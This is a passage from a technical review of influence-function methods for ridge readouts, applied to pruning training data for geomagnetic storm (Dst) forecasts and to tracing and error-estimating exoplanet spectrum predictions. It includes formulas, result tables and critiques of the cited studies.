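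Camporeale's experiment had about 13,600 training hours, 3,400 held-out hours and 50 features. The exact scores would take about 2 million multiplications per removal. The printed algorithm rebuilds the whole of S, which takes about 47 million. The text describes a quicker version that computes only the row for the worst-predicted hour and takes about 0.7 million. The exact scores would therefore need at most a few times as many multiplications as either version.

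An exact score can also cover the whole held-out set. Each step of PARIS looks at only one held-out hour, so a faulty reading could steer many removals. Camporeale suggests using several hard examples at once in future work. For squared loss, the change in the total over all held-out examples is

2e_k gᵀA⁻¹φ_k + e_k² φ_kᵀA⁻¹GA⁻¹φ_k, with g = Σ_v r_vφ_v and G = Σ_v φ_vφ_vᵀ.

Scoring every training hour this way takes about 34 million multiplications, fewer than rebuilding S requires. If rare hours matter more, an analyst can give them larger weights in both sums.

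### Results on geomagnetic storms

Camporeale tested PARIS on forecasts of the Dst index, which measures how much a disturbance from the Sun weakens the Earth's magnetic field. The index is measured in nanoteslas (nT) and is more negative for stronger storms. The data cover 17,200 hours from 100 storms. The network predicts the index one hour ahead from a six-hour history of solar-wind and magnetic-field measurements, without recent values of the index itself.

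Each of the 20 strongest storms served once as the test set. The 20 next strongest storms formed the held-out set that guided the pruning, and the remaining storms formed the training set. The design is sound because the test storm was not used for pruning and neighbouring hours of a storm were always in the same set.

The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), averaged over the 20 test storms, and the RMSE on the 1% of test hours with the lowest index. Focal loss gives more weight to hours that the network predicts badly, DenseWeight gives more weight to rare target values, and SMOGN adds synthetic rare examples. XGBoost is an ensemble of decision trees.

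| Method | Average RMSE (nT) | RMSE on the most extreme 1% (nT) |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 30.75 | 112.56 |
| Focal loss | 30.62 | 114.56 |
| DenseWeight | 29.66 | 97.46 |
| PARIS | 30.32 | 75.02 |
| XGBoost | 32.71 | 204.71 |
| SMOGN | 42.96 | 242.44 |

PARIS removed 74% of the training hours on average and kept overall accuracy about the same. It did not clearly improve accuracy, since it beat the unpruned network on 10 of the 20 storms and did worse on the other 10. The average gain was 0.43 nT, with a standard error of about 1.1 nT across storms. Camporeale writes in the conclusion that PARIS had the lowest overall error, but DenseWeight's was lower.

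The improvement on extreme hours is much larger. Camporeale reports errors for nested groups of test hours, from the lowest 1% of index values to the lowest 50%. If these groups pool hours from all the test storms, subtracting one group's total squared error from the next group's gives the RMSE in each separate band.

| Test hours, from most to least severe | No pruning | DenseWeight | PARIS |
|---|---|---|---|
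| Lowest 1% | 112.6 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| 1% to 5% | 78.0 | 70.2 | 62.8 |
| 5% to 10% | 64.7 | 62.0 | 70.8 |
| 10% to 20% | 42.9 | 40.2 | 49.3 |
| 20% to 50% | 23.9 | 22.4 | 25.6 |

PARIS was more accurate than the unpruned network in the most extreme 5% of hours but less accurate in the three milder bands, which may be a good exchange for a warning system. DenseWeight was more accurate than the unpruned network in all five bands, though it improved less than PARIS on the worst hours. The result for the lowest 1% may depend on a few storms, because it covers only about 34 hours and extreme hours tend to occur together.

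### What could explain the gain

Camporeale does not report a control that removes the same number of hours at random. Without one, the fact that a quarter of the data was enough is only weak evidence about the scores, because neighbouring hours share most of their inputs, so the training set is probably very repetitive.

Removing training examples at random can work surprisingly well on repetitive data. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested two popular scores that rank examples by how hard a classifier finds them. They could remove about 40% of a synthetic dataset, 90% of their handwritten digits and 40% of their CIFAR-10 images with almost no loss of accuracy. At those levels, using the scores gave about 2 percentage points more accuracy than random removal on CIFAR-10, and a smaller gain on the other two datasets. When very little data remained, random removal did better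 than either score. They suggest that a small training set needs a mixture of easy and hard examples.

Random removal from the whole training set keeps the same proportion of quiet and stormy hours, so it probably would not reproduce the gain on extreme storms. A second control should remove quiet hours at random and keep the stormy ones. *A Selective Under-Sampling (SUS) Method For Imbalanced Regression* (Aleksic and García-Remesal, 2025) included a control of this kind. The SUS method itself uses no held-out predictions. It keeps every example with a rare label and thins out common examples that have close neighbours with similar labels.

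When the task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph, removing common examples at random as a control lowered the mean squared error from 138.1 to 134.1 on one collection of photographs and raised it from 101.6 to 106.1 on the other. Selective removal, with the same setting for both collections, lowered the errors to 132.0 and 99.0. Across all the experiments, selective removal beat random removal about 60% of the time. In one setting, about one random run in 20 had at least ten times the usual error, so a random control needs many repetitions.

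*Error Distribution Smoothing* (2025) also removes redundant training examples without using influence scores. It removes them from regions where the data are dense relative to the complexity of the function, which reduced the largest prediction errors on simulated and real physics data. Better forecasts of rare cases are therefore not by themselves evidence that PARIS identifies harmful examples.

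The scores may still have contributed, even though they don't measure deletion. The network probably underestimates the most extreme storms, which makes r_v negative in the hours that PARIS targets. The outputs of its last hidden layer are never negative, so the inner products aren't negative either, and S_vk has the same sign as the training residual r_k. With a large λ, PARIS would then remove hours in which the network had overestimated the storm. Refitting without those hours pushes predictions towards stronger storms, which would reduce the errors in extreme hours and increase them in moderate ones. The banded table shows this pattern.

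With a small λ, PARIS would instead remove hours that the readout already fits well. Many of these are probably quiet, so removing them would resemble thinning out the common cases. Knowing how strong the removed hours were would help to separate the two explanations, but Camporeale does not report this. If the second explanation is right, PARIS may also be risky on data with wrong labels. Freese and Theunissen found that when many labels were wrong, removing easy examples first left the wrongly labelled ones until last, and accuracy collapsed.

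PARIS also used the true index values of the 20 strong held-out storms to make roughly 10,000 choices about the training data, while the other networks used them only to decide when to stop training. Adding these storms to the training set might improve the forecasts just as much. The most direct test of the deletion rule would be to run the same loop with the exact score and compare the results on the same test storms.

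### Tracing exoplanet spectra to training examples

Grens, Simões and colleagues (2026) used a ridge readout in *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* to explain predictions rather than to prune data. They designed the method for Ariel, a European Space Agency mission to study about 1,000 planets around other stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, its atmosphere absorbs some of the starlight, and the amount absorbed at each wavelength forms a spectrum. The model predicts this spectrum in 55 wavelength channels from changes in the star's brightness. Nobody will know the true spectra of these planets, so operators won't be able to compute scores that need held-out labels.

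The model is an extreme learning machine, a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never change. The layer has 5,000 units, and a ridge readout with λ = 1 maps their outputs to the spectrum. The training examples don't affect the features, so the exact deletion formula applies to the whole model, not just its last layer. The data are simulated observations of 851 planets. After preprocessing, there are ten examples per planet, each with a different pattern of spots on the star. Grens and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and kept each planet's examples in the same fold.

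They define influence as the cross-leverage multiplied by the fitted value minus the true value of the training example. In the notation used here, this is

−M_vj r_j,

the influence function's estimate of how the prediction on v changes when example j is deleted. A positive value means that removing the example would raise the prediction. The calculation uses the training labels but needs no label for v.

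### Two matrices with one name

Grens and colleagues call M_vj the "representer value". Camporeale uses S_vj = α_jφ_vᵀφ_j, and both cite Yeh and colleagues for the idea. The two quantities come from the same formula. With k_v for the inner products between v and the training examples, and C = (K + λI)⁻¹, the prediction is

ŷ_v = k_vᵀCy.

Multiplying C by y first gives the dual coefficients, and the prediction becomes a sum of the terms S_vj. Multiplying k_vᵀ by C first gives the cross-leverages, and the prediction becomes a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ_j M_vj y_j. The table shows the terms for the running example.

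| Quantity | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 0), mislabelled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_vj | 1.33 | 5.33 | −6.00 | 0.67 |
| M_vj | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| M_vj y_j | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe representer methods as splitting a prediction into contributions from individual training examples. That description fits S_vj and M_vj y_j, each of which sums to the prediction over the training examples j, but it doesn't fit M_vj alone.

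M_vj depends only on the features, so it can't be used to detect a wrong training label, while S_vj contains the training residual, which depends on the label. Dropping the term M_vj y_j from its sum gives the prediction of a readout refitted with label j changed to 0. Dropping S_vj from its sum gives the prediction with all the other dual coefficients held at their old values. Neither is the prediction of a readout refitted without example j.

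### Flagging suspicious training examples without held-out labels

To find training examples worth checking, Grens and colleagues multiply the influence by the training residual again and drop the sign. The score is

|M_vj| r_j².

A score called harmfulness is high when a prediction depends strongly on a training example that the model fits badly. It has been compared to Cook's distance and, like Cook's distance, has no sign, so it can't separate harmful examples from helpful ones.

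In the running example, the scores are 0.06 for (1, 1), 0.47 for (2, 2) and 0.40 for the mislabelled pair. The pair (2, 2) scores highest, although it is a correct example and helps this prediction more than the other two do. Replacing the ordinary residuals with leave-one-out residuals changes the scores to 0.07, 0.88 and 2.50, which puts the mislabelled pair first. The order is better in this case, but the scores still don't show whether removing an example would help.

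Grens and colleagues say that a flagged example need not make the prediction worse. They present the flags as a way to point astronomers to training spectra that might need removal or a lower weight. In both of their illustrations, six of the ten examples with the highest harm scores were also among the ten most influential. They point out that this overlap follows from the definition of the score, which includes influence. The test planets were simulated and their true spectra were available, so the same data could be used to check how many of the flagged examples are harmful, but the study used the true spectra only to measure prediction errors.

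A training example could be highly influential without closely resembling the planet being tested. For 1,710 test cases, Grens and colleagues compared the predicted spectrum with the true spectra of the 50 nearest and 50 most influential training examples. The influential spectra matched the prediction's shape almost as well as the nearest ones did, but their difference from it in scale was six times as large (0.63 compared with 0.10). Grens and colleagues attribute this to the training residual, which can give a badly fitted example a lot of influence even if its spectrum looks different. Planets with strong signals may also tend to have larger absolute residuals, because the squared loss does not adjust for the size of the signal.

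### Why true deletion effects lie on a steeper line

Grens and colleagues checked their influence scores by deleting training examples and refitting the model. The estimated and actual changes in the predictions had a strong positive correlation. In a plot of actual against estimated changes, a few points lay almost exactly on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The others followed a steeper line because the actual changes were larger than the estimates.

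The missing factor is 1/(1 − h_j), where h_j is the example's leverage, as Grens and colleagues recognise. An example with low leverage stays close to the diagonal, and several examples with similar leverage fall on one steeper line. The factor could be large in this model, which has 5,000 features for about 6,810 training examples in each fold. With a very weak penalty, the average leverage could reach 0.73, and the actual effect of an example with that leverage would be almost four times the estimate. The ridge penalty and correlations between the features bring the average down.

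Computing all the influence scores for the five folds took 75 seconds. Refitting the model 25 times took 65 seconds, and at that speed, leaving out every training example in turn would have taken about 24 hours. Dividing each score by 1 − h_j, where h_j is the training example's leverage, would give the same answers as the refits in little more than the original 75 seconds, because the program already solves the system that gives the leverages.

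It might be more useful to delete all ten examples of a planet together. They share the same true spectrum, so a mistake in the simulation of that planet could affect all of them. Deleting only one may have little effect, because the other nine are similar. The group formula for ridge regression would give the exact effect of deleting all ten from a ten-by-ten matrix.

### Estimating a prediction's error from influence scores

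Grens and colleagues also used influence to estimate how wrong a new prediction might be. For each wavelength channel c, they square the influence of every training example and add the squares. They divide the sum by the squared prediction, average over the 55 channels and take the square root:

E_v = √[(1/55) Σ_c Σ_j (M_vj r_jc)²/ŷ_vc²].

Squaring stops positive and negative influences from cancelling. The inner sum closely resembles the infinitesimal jackknife estimate of a prediction's variance, which describes how much the prediction would vary across new training sets of the same kind. In the running example, the square root of the inner sum is 0.54, while the actual error is 1.33.

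On simulated planets outside the training set, the proxy had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the percentage error of the predicted spectrum and 0.81 with the spectral angle. The spectral angle is the angle between the predicted and true spectra when treated as vectors, so it compares their shapes and ignores their overall scale. Grens and colleagues repeated the test on an ensemble of 300 extreme learning machines, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. Using influence scores from the first 30, they found correlations of 0.69 and 0.83, respectively.

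These correlations are high enough to help an operator decide which predictions to check first. However, part of the agreement may arise because the proxy divides by the predicted signal and the percentage error divides by the true signal, so a planet with a faint signal will tend to have a high value for both. The spectral angle has no such division, although faint signals may also have less accurate shapes. Grens and colleagues don't compare the proxy with a simpler warning sign, such as predicted signal strength alone. If that ranked the errors equally well, the influence calculation would add little to the error estimate.

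The proxy also can't detect an error that all the training data share. If the simulations misrepresent the telescope's noise or the planets' atmospheres, the model can still fit the simulations closely. The residuals, and therefore the proxy, will then be small even when predictions for real planets are wrong.
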